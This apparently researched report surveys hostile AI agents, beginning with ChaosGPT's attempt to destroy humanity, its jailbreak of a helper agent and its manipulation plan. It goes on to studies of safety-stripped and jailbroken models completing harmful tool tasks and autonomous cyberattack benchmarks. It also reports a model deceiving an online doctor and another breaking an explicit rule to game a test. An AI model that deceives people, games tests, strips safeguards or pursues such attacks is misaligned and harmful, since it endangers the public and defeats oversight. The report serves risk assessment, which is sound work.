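The agent's planning was poor from the first cycle. Under "thoughts", the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It planned to search Google for them, write an article about the results, and design strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. The whole problem of how to destroy humanity fell under the third step, which the reported output doesn't break down any further.

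The agent learned about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear device ever detonated, from a news article. The Soviet Union tested the bomb in 1961, and the agent had no way of getting one. It then tweeted about the bomb. The model's output justified the tweet as a way to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

ChaosGPT then had a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming, a crude jailbreak. That failed too, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

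This is the only point where a stripped model might have made a difference. A stripped helper would probably have done the research instead of refusing, but ChaosGPT would have gained very little, because the research consisted of web searches it could do itself.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, one of the first reports, put the total effect at two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One tweet called humans "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". Press coverage then brought a larger audience. Know Your Meme's *Choasgpt* recorded 119,000 views of the video in its first week and just over 400 likes for the more popular tweet. By the time Harrison Dupré wrote *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, the account had about 10,000 followers, but most were probably onlookers, and the comments contained far more derision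 than praise.

A second video followed within about a week. The model's output ranked the goals by how achievable they were. It set aside destroying humanity and global dominance because the agent lacked the resources for either, and chose to control people through manipulation. The plan was to read the replies to its tweets, answer them, look up manipulation techniques and win people over by appealing to their emotions. Under "criticism", the model wrote that its methods should be legal, to avoid complications that might interfere with the ultimate goal.

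The ranking was the most sensible reasoning in the episode, but what followed was hopeless. The model's output described Twitter as a place to manipulate people while concealing its true intentions. The account then announced that "the masses are easily swayed" and added the hashtags "#Domination" and "#Control", according to Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*. A user on the OpenAI forum said Twitter eventually banned the account.

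### Which model it ran on

Reports disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* says it used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* implies that it used GPT-4. The confusion may come from Auto-GPT's publicity, quoted by IFLScience, which described the program as "driven by GPT-4" although it could run on either model. Both accounts could be partly right if GPT-4 ran the main loop and GPT-3.5 ran the helpers. GPT-3.5 has slightly better support because The Decoder's account is the most specific, but nobody seems to have settled the matter.

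Either way, ChaosGPT's creator gave it a hostile goal without stripping the safety training from the closed model it ran on. Getting past the model's safety filters seems to have taken no more than assigning it a character and five goals and running it in a loop. It probably helped that each request was fairly mild by itself. Looking up a famous bomb is a history question, and a pompous tweet about the end of mankind could pass for fiction.

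OpenAI could have stopped the agent because it ran on a closed model. One reader of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that OpenAI could ban such an agent from its API. The agent would have to get past OpenAI before it could wipe everyone out. An agent running on an open-weight model has no equivalent "stop button", which matters much more for a capable agent than it did for ChaosGPT.

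### Why it got nowhere

ChaosGPT's failure had little to do with its goal, because Auto-GPT also failed at harmless jobs. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi looked for things the program had accomplished in its first weeks and found almost nothing beyond some market research. It got distracted or confused, went in circles and left work half finished. A LessWrong commenter who had tried both Auto-GPT and BabyAGI found that they strayed off course even when writing blog posts from a list. The commenter realized that much of the success in an ordinary chat comes from a person's constant hints and corrections. Continuous mode ran Auto-GPT without them.

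Developers attributed the loops to poor memory. The model could process only a limited amount of text at once, so it lost track of what it had already tried and tried it again. Auto-GPT could save notes to files, and the first video's title included the words "Internet and Memory". But one user on the OpenAI forum guessed that ChaosGPT kept its memory in its helper agents and lost it whenever the laptop was off. Some information did carry over between the two videos, if only because the earlier tweets were public.

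Every cycle also cost money because it required another paid call to OpenAI. The New Atlantis describes Auto-GPT as running until it finished the task or used up its user's budget, and ChaosGPT's goals meant it was likely to use up the budget first.

Even with better planning and memory, ChaosGPT would have had nothing dangerous to work with. Running code was probably its most powerful tool, but its reported activity was mostly searches, messages and tweets. Vice concluded from the second video that the program could barely manipulate people, let alone collect weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that it lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. The two are connected, because an agent that was good at breaking into computers could have obtained access nobody had given it.

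### A joke or a warning

Many people laughed at the agent. A user of Auto-GPT's chat server posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice quoted the comment and disagreed. On OpenAI's forum, people called the project clickbait and compared the agent to a troll. One thought it was making all the mistakes of a classic villain, perhaps because so much of the available text about taking over the world is about film and cartoon villains. The same explanation came up earlier for models with emergent misalignment, and it fits this agent's behavior, which included tweeting its secret plans.

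Some people who took AI risk seriously also found the videos reassuring. One LessWrong commenter had expected ChaosGPT to act aimlessly and make no progress toward its objective, and found it even worse than expected. The commenter took this as some evidence that connecting language models together would never produce a generally intelligent system. That inference was reasonable for the models of 2023 but a poor guide to later ones, since agents have become far more capable while still running on much the same kind of loop.

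Others thought the important thing was that somebody had done it at all. People skeptical of AI risk often ask why an AI would want to destroy humanity, and thezvi answered that humans are going to tell it to. The Center for AI Safety similarly argued that if AI systems that can cause severe harm ever exist, one person is enough to ask for that harm, a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that if a recipe for a rogue AI became generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people would be enough.

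One LessWrong reader had been imagining elaborate ways a well-meant AI might go wrong, but now saw that "some idiot" could write the next ChaosGPT in ten minutes. Another wanted the programmer prosecuted. A third replied that the project was almost certainly a crime already, to the extent that it was dangerous, as rolling a boulder down a hill would be.

I think the people who saw ChaosGPT as a warning were right that someone will always tell an agent to destroy humanity. It is much weaker evidence about people who mean it. The programmer's motives are unknown, but anyone seriously trying to kill people would need patience, money and secrecy, and would have little reason to film the attempt and open a Twitter account for it, as this programmer did.

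Arguably, it was also good that this happened early. People were clearly going to turn language models into agents, so thezvi preferred that they start with weak ones, so the dangers would appear gradually and leave time to correct mistakes. That argument works only if people treat the early failures as warnings, and the jokes suggest that many did not.

### Later attempts

Few other attempts with better models are on record, though there should be more by now if someone will always try. *RogueGPT* (2024) describes a customized ChatGPT that wrote a plan for exterminating humanity when its testers asked for one, but the model was closed and there was no agent to carry out the plan.

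The closest thing to a successor appeared in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents built on OpenClaw, a newer agent platform. An account there posted a manifesto calling for total human extinction. The post received tens of thousands of upvotes, according to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*, but little discussion. Another agent complained of the manifesto's "edgy teenage energy" and pointed out that humans had created AI agents.

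The manifesto is worse evidence than ChaosGPT because it is only a piece of writing, and nobody can be sure that an agent wrote it. A security researcher who examined the site told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to tell an agent's post from one by a person posing as an agent. The researcher had also been able to edit any existing post. Upvotes on the site mean very little, because many of the accounts may not be separate agents. The site listed more than 1.6 million agents but had only about 17,000 human owners in its database, and the researcher's own agent had registered a million accounts.

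Even if an agent did write the manifesto without prompting, it would be weak evidence of a hostile goal. Tech Brew (2026) argued that any version of Moltbook would probably have included one, because people have written so many stories about robots taking over the world. The site also had many identically worded messages, which looked more like spam or human nudging than independent output.

Nobody seems to have publicly documented an agent that ran on a stripped open-weight model with the goal of destroying humanity, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The public knows about ChaosGPT because its creator posted videos of it. If someone gave the same five goals to a stripped model on a home computer, no AI company would have a record of the model's output, and other people would have little reason to notice an agent that achieved as little as ChaosGPT did.

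## What do stripped models do when they are given tools?

ChaosGPT had a hostile goal, but it ran on a closed model with its safety training intact. In 2024, three researchers instead gave stripped open-weight models a few tools and a list of small crimes to carry out. The stripped models completed nearly all of them, but even the original models, which still had their safety training, completed most. Later research also suggests that training a model to refuse in conversation often does much less to stop it from carrying out harmful tasks.

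### Small crimes with simulated tools

In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) abliterated Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models and put each in a simple scaffold. The agents could search the web, send and receive email on a simulated server, pay from a simulated cryptocurrency wallet, and read files in a mock home directory.

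The 28 harmful tasks included phishing, blackmail, bribery, harassment, stealing passwords from files and buying illegal goods. Another 24 tasks, such as checking facts or donating to a charity, were harmless.

In ordinary chat, the original models refused all 28 harmful requests. When run as an agent, the original 70-billion-parameter model completed 18 of the tasks, refused 7 and failed at 3 for other reasons. The 8-billion-parameter model also completed 18, but refused 3 and failed at 7. (One caption in the paper describes the smaller model as refusing most of the harmful tasks, which contradicts the paper's results.) After abliteration, both models completed 26 of the 28 tasks and refused none.

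The researchers told every model that no rules bound it and named it after a murderous computer in a Harlan Ellison story. This mild jailbreak probably raised compliance somewhat, but it can't explain why the models behaved differently in chat than with tools, because they had the same instructions in the chats where they refused everything.

The smaller model completed eight more tasks after abliteration, but it had refused only three before, so those refusals can't explain the whole improvement. The researchers checked only the final output of each run, so some of the other failures may have been refusals partway through. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because there were so few tasks. On the harmless tasks, both models did slightly worse after abliteration, falling from 21 to 19 and from 22 to 19 out of 24, but these drops are too small to mean much.

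The experiment is good evidence that a stripped model will use tools for harmful ends, but poor evidence of how well it can do so. An 8-billion-parameter model did exactly as well as one almost nine times its size, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to measure skill. For some tasks, the only check was the agent's own report that it had succeeded. The researchers wrote the simulated people's replies in advance, so the tasks didn't test whether an agent could persuade anyone. In the bribery task, the official offered only to consider the matter after payment. The agent's payment counted as a success, although a real official might have taken the money and done nothing. All the tasks were short, so they can't show whether a stripped agent could keep up an attack for hours.

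### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and better-scored test from the same year. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, with four versions of each task. Every task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order, with information from one step carried into the next. The tools are simulated. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent a message to the right address, with partial credit for passing some of them. Each task also has a harmless counterpart that requires the same skills.

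Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model, refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and scored 82.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 48.9%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. The team also rewrote many of the tasks as questions for a chatbot. GPT-4o refused 73% of these questions but only 50% of the matching agent tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95% and 89%. Both models refused the questions more often than the tasks, as in the Llama experiment, but the gap was far smaller.

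The more important result for hostile agents is that jailbroken models kept most of their competence. An agent that complies but botches the work isn't much use to a criminal, so the team compared jailbroken agents on harmful tasks with ordinary agents on harmless versions of the same tasks. The jailbreak was a fixed text originally written for chatbots. It cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate to 16.7%. On the harmful tasks Claude didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 89.9% on the harmless ones.

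Work on the jailbreak tax found that other jailbreaks damage a model's abilities much more. This one probably did less damage because it left the request in plain language and the tasks were fairly easy. The models in this test had not been stripped, but stripping usually reduces a model's abilities less than a jailbreak does, so a well-made stripped agent should also stay competent at tasks of this kind.

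The jailbreak had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 405B, which refused 91% of the tasks without it and 92% with it, so a criminal would have had more reason to strip that model.

### One model, very different refusal rates

The AgentHarm results for Llama are also the main reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 28-task experiment. Llama 3.1 70B refused a quarter of the tasks in that experiment but 70% of those in AgentHarm.

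Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open-weight models on the AgentHarm tasks, changing the setting in stages from chat to action. Refusal rates fell in all eight. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 94% to 10%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B's from 97% to 30%.

Telling a model to behave as an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers showed it a list of usable tools, even when the instructions still asked for an answer in prose. At that stage, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 40% of the requests. Refusals fell again when the researchers told the model to use the tools.

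This table shows how often the original Llama 3.1 models refused harmful agent tasks in the three studies.

| Study | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 11% | 25% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 94% | 70% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | 10% | 61% |

The last two rows are based on very similar tasks, yet the smaller model refused nearly everything in one study and hardly anything in the other. The AgentHarm team had trouble getting Llama models to write valid tool calls and gave them a special format. It also used an AI model to judge whether a run was a refusal, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the tested model had called the relevant tools. Llama 3.1's refusal rate as an agent depends on the instructions, the tools and the scoring as well as the model, so no single figure is the true rate. This helps a hostile operator, who can try several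 setups and keep whichever one works.

### Why refusals weaken when a model can act

Most of the evidence suggests that models still recognize harm in a request when it involves tools, but are less likely to refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the models' activations, whether or not tools were present. In chat, the models usually refused even mildly harmful requests, but with tools they tended to comply until the signal of harm was much stronger.

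Refusals were also easier to remove when models had tools. As the researchers gradually removed the refusal direction, models stopped refusing agent tasks before they stopped refusing chat requests. The researchers consider this only suggestive, since the edit may not have acted equally on both kinds of refusal. If the finding holds, an edit strong enough to stop refusals in chat should be more than enough to stop them in agent tasks.

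*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law that each had refused in chat, and measured how often the same model made an unsafe tool call when given tools. The share ranged from 10% for Cohere's Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. It did not track model size, since Llama 3.1 70B was in between at 23%.

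They also removed the refusal direction and counted unsafe calls again. The rate rose by half in Command R, from a low 12% to 18%, and barely changed in Mistral 7B, but it fell from 46% to 24% in Qwen3-14B. These results are weak evidence that stripping adds little to an agent, because the edit clearly failed in some of the models. It made Qwen3 refuse more often in chat and made Google's Gemma 3 produce gibberish. Command R, where unsafe calls rose, is the most informative case because it was the only model in which the direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves harmless behavior unchanged.

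A model can even refuse in writing and make a forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested three closed and three open-weight models, mostly on requests for protected records. When instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also made a forbidden tool call in 79% of the runs where it refused in writing. A text-only test would have counted those runs as safe.

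With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models avoided them in 21% to 33%. Most of Claude's lead came from the 74% of its runs in which it used no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, every model avoided forbidden calls less than a quarter of the time. The closed models GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast did little better than the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7.

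The test was strict, because in most of its settings any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as a violation, even though looking up a record is far from an attack. It is still a fair test of whether models that refuse a request in words also refrain from acting on it, and most of these models did not.

### Open-weight and closed models on websites and phones

These tests used simulated tools, and many scored a single action. More realistic tests have agents click through websites and phone apps as a person would, which also shows whether they can finish the task.

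*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 250 harmful tasks and 250 similar harmless ones, using working copies of four kinds of website, including a forum and an online shop. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-VL 72B refused 0.7% of the harmful tasks. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B refused 11%, GPT-4o 31% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%.

Completion rates are less certain, because the paper gives GPT-4o's rate as 34.7% in one place and 22.8% in another. People read through two models' runs on a subset of 150 tasks. Qwen2-VL completed 22% of them and tried but failed at 77%, while Claude completed 6%. So Qwen's safety training had practically no effect on these tasks, and the harm was limited because the model wasn't very good at using websites.

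Claude's refusals were not very robust either. When a person split a task into innocent-looking steps and gave them to the agent one at a time, Claude went along with all 49 tasks the team tried this way. This requires someone to supervise every step, which removes much of the advantage of having an agent, whereas a stripped model can take the whole instruction at once.

By 2026, small open-weight models had become good at this kind of work. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real phones with ordinary commercial apps. The 50 tasks included harassment, fraud, fake reviews and buying restricted goods. A person approved each action and blocked the last one if it would have done harm. AutoGLM-Phone, an open-weight model from Z.AI, completed 48 tasks and refused none. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which runs on one consumer graphics card, completed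 39 and also refused none. It averaged 58 seconds per task across the phone tests, compared with 78 for a person.

Among the closed models, GPT-5.4 refused 38 tasks and completed 3, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7 and completed 43. In a separate trial, a user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to make a purchase that required a prescription, and the model invented a medical history to get one from an online doctor. The user had not asked for the deception.

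The table compares refusal rates on harmful tasks in three of these tests. Nobody had deliberately stripped any of the models.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Mistral Large 2: 1%; Llama 3.1 405B: 91% | GPT-4o: 49%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 85% |
| Tur and colleagues | Qwen2-VL 72B: 0.7%; Llama 3.2 90B: 11% | GPT-4o: 31%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 64% |
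| Sun and colleagues, on phones | AutoGLM-Phone: 0%; GUI-Owl-1.5-8B: 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 14%; GPT-5.4: 76% |

Open-weight models usually refuse less than closed models, but the two groups overlap, and a model's developer seems to matter at least as much as whether its weights are public.

Sun and colleagues suggest an explanation for the phone agents' zeros. GUI-Owl is a Qwen model that its developers trained further to operate phones, and this extra training may have accidentally worn away its safety training. That would fit the earlier finding that even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. The model could still recognize harm when the researchers asked it to judge misuse tasks instead of carrying them out. It labeled 69% of them harmful and made no mistakes on a set of harmless ones.

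The team defined misuse by Chinese regulations, so some tasks involved posts that flaunt wealth or argue against marriage, which many developers would never have trained a model to refuse. Only about 5% of the cases from which the team built its tasks concerned illegal or regulated goods. A refusal rate of zero is still remarkable for a set that included threats and fraud, but it doesn't mean that the models complied with 50 requests for help with serious crimes.

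### Harm that nobody mentions

An agent can also do harm that its user never asked for. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office jobs in which the agent could notice the danger only by combining facts from different screens. In one, a colleague wants to book a hot tub session for a client whose record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water that hot.

The general-purpose models in one group, which included DeepSeek's V4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. The closed Claude and GPT models did so in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they often failed to act at all. Three of the five closed set-ups finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the same jobs.

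This tests whether agents notice harm, not whether they refuse a malicious order, so it bears only indirectly on hostile agents. But it suggests that many agents would carry out one part of a harmful plan if that part looked ordinary by itself. An operator who can divide a plan into such parts may not need a stripped model.

In the same experiment, the harmful action became much rarer in the first group, at 1% to 22% of runs, when the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence. These models were using the same tools on the same screens, so a model with tools can still avoid harm. The exceptions were two models built specially for operating computers, which took the harmful action in 72% and 51% of runs despite the warning.

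### Models that do refuse

Some open-weight models still refused most harmful tasks when they had tools. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 79% of the harmful agent tasks and Google's Gemma 4 12B refused 78%, compared with 100% and 93% in chat. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the figures may not hold for agents that reason at length before each action. But the results for these two models and the closed GPT-5.4 show that a developer can produce a model that often refuses harmful agent tasks.

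Safety instructions also help. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, models sometimes refused a request but made an unsafe tool call anyway. Adding a safety reminder cut the share of refusals where this happened from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The reminder protects a business that wants a safe agent, but a hostile operator can leave it out.

How much stripping adds therefore depends on the model and the task. It adds nothing to AutoGLM-Phone on tasks the model never refuses, but it could add a great deal to gpt-oss-20b, which refuses four in five harmful agent tasks. Stripping probably also matters for openly destructive instructions, since models with tools tend to refuse when the harm is obvious. On the phone tasks, for instance, Gemini and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro refused harassment and abuse several times as often as fraud, which can look like ordinary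 messaging.

Long jobs also give a model more chances to refuse. GPT-5.4 refused 38% of the phone tasks at the first step, but 76% of a smaller set when it had to carry them through to the end. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 4% and 14%. If an agent had a 5% chance of refusing at each step, independently of the others, it would get through a five-step errand without refusing 77% of the time, but through a 50-step operation only 8% of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, and an operator can restart a run that stops. Even so, a refusal rate that causes little trouble in these short tests could be a serious obstacle in a long operation, and using a stripped model would largely remove that obstacle.

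## How far can open-weight agents get in a cyberattack?

Cyberattack is the best-measured kind of harm that an agent could do by itself. Testers can build a simulated network, set an agent to attack it and measure how far it gets, without endangering anyone or relying on a rater's opinion of how dangerous an answer looks. In July 2026, an open-weight model took over a small, weakly defended simulated company from start to finish in one of ten attempts. The best closed models did so in more than half of their attempts, and by December two of them could reliably beat a much harder network.

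### The gap in July 2026

The fullest public comparison of open-weight and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well. Each open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the closed model it matched.

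The first test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years in computer security, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and also found it similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, so the match doesn't depend on one set of tasks.

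The second test used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network for trying out attacks) that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Its designers planted a chain of weaknesses that takes 32 steps to exploit. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months across both tests, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

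Mistakes add up over many steps, as refusals do, so a larger gap on long attacks is not surprising. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row 19% of the time, while one that got each step right 99% of the time would do so 72% of the time. Real agents can retry a step, so the true effect is smaller.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, suggests that open-weight models can seem strong but generalize less well than closed ones. AISI's data can't confirm this explanation. AISI points out that an agent may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the second problem but probably not the first. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to get the most out of them.

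### Cost and refusals

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

At those prices, one Opus run on the range costs as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro. The lower price helps an attacker with many possible targets, but not one who needs to get past a step that V4-Pro can't do. The figures use the developers' advertised prices for their own services. Someone who wants to keep an attack private would have to rent or buy the hardware, which could cost more or less depending on how heavily they used it.

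Refusals barely hindered AISI's tests, even though nobody had stripped the models' safety training. V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, mostly ones that involved taking a program apart to see how it worked, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. A stripped copy would therefore have saved them a little time, but it probably wouldn't have got much further.

### One full success for Kimi K3

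Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before the company published the weights. Part of their assessment, published by CAISI (2026), used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each one into an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw.

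ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress toward arbitrary code execution, the final and most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models reached the final stage in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never reached it, so its whole score came from unfinished exploits, which might save an expert some work but would be of little use to an agent working alone.

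On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs. Four closed models had done this before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate is 10%, an operator who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. That many attempts are possible on a simulated network, but a real company might notice the first one. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

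The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks even with its safeguards on, so in this comparison only the closed US models needed something like stripping.

Kimi K3 was weak at hacking for a model that did so well in other fields. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it on the output of Anthropic's Fable, as the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have seen few examples of advanced hacking in that output. This explanation fits the scores, but it depends on an allegation, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

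### GLM-5.3

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, and briefly held back the model's weights in August.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which calls the company by another name, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, at launch. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored slightly lower, 83.8%, at its own launch. GLM-5.3 also scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's result. Japan's AI Safety Institute likewise found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

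GLM-5.3 still found whole attacks hard. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios modeled on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of them and completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

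GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws, trailed them at turning flaws into exploits, and completed fewer than a quarter of the full attacks. Different groups ran these tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2: open-weight models do worst on the tests that most resemble a real attack.

Even the skill at finding flaws may be weaker than tests suggest. In another experiment, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. When Irregular forbade this, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Memory would help much less with real flaws, which are usually part of the original code.

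But memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results. Before the launch, Z.AI worked with university researchers and Chinese security firms to try the model on real software, and ChinaTechNews reports 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Many had gone unnoticed for years. The experts presumably helped find them, so this shows what GLM-5.3 can do with expert help rather than what it can do alone.

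Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion because it is a competitor and had restricted access to Mythos Preview over the same danger. But CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Irregular's result also supports this conclusion.

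Irregular saw no refusals, while Anthropic found that safeguards sometimes stopped an attacker. The two companies used different tasks, and refusals in agents vary widely with the set-up. An attacker who met a refusal could switch to a copy of the model with its safety training removed.

### Is the gap still closing?

Later estimates don't show the lag continuing to shrink. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines about 15 hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scores about the same as closed models did six to seven months earlier. A study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported earlier in the year, put the lag at about 5.7 months.

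These figures agree fairly well on the size of the gap, given how differently the researchers got them, but not on whether it is narrowing or widening. AISI compared two models with their nearest closed equivalents and found a narrower gap than in 2025, but six to seven months is within the range it measured for that year. A lag measured in months also changes abruptly when a developer releases an unusually good model. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, so a single release can extend the closed models' lead by as much as the entire existing gap.

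### The closed frontier in December

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, without human help.

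GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* and told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

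AISI has so far reported results on Zero Energy only for OpenAI's models. Moonshot itself ranks Kimi K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so Kimi K3 would be very unlikely to succeed. GLM-5.3 is harder to judge, but it completes three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, so it is probably not close to succeeding.

The table compares the open-weight models with the closed ones. The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra come from their developers, and AISI and CAISI measured the rest.

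| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | The Last Ones, average step (of 32) | The Last Ones, full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | No figure | No figure |
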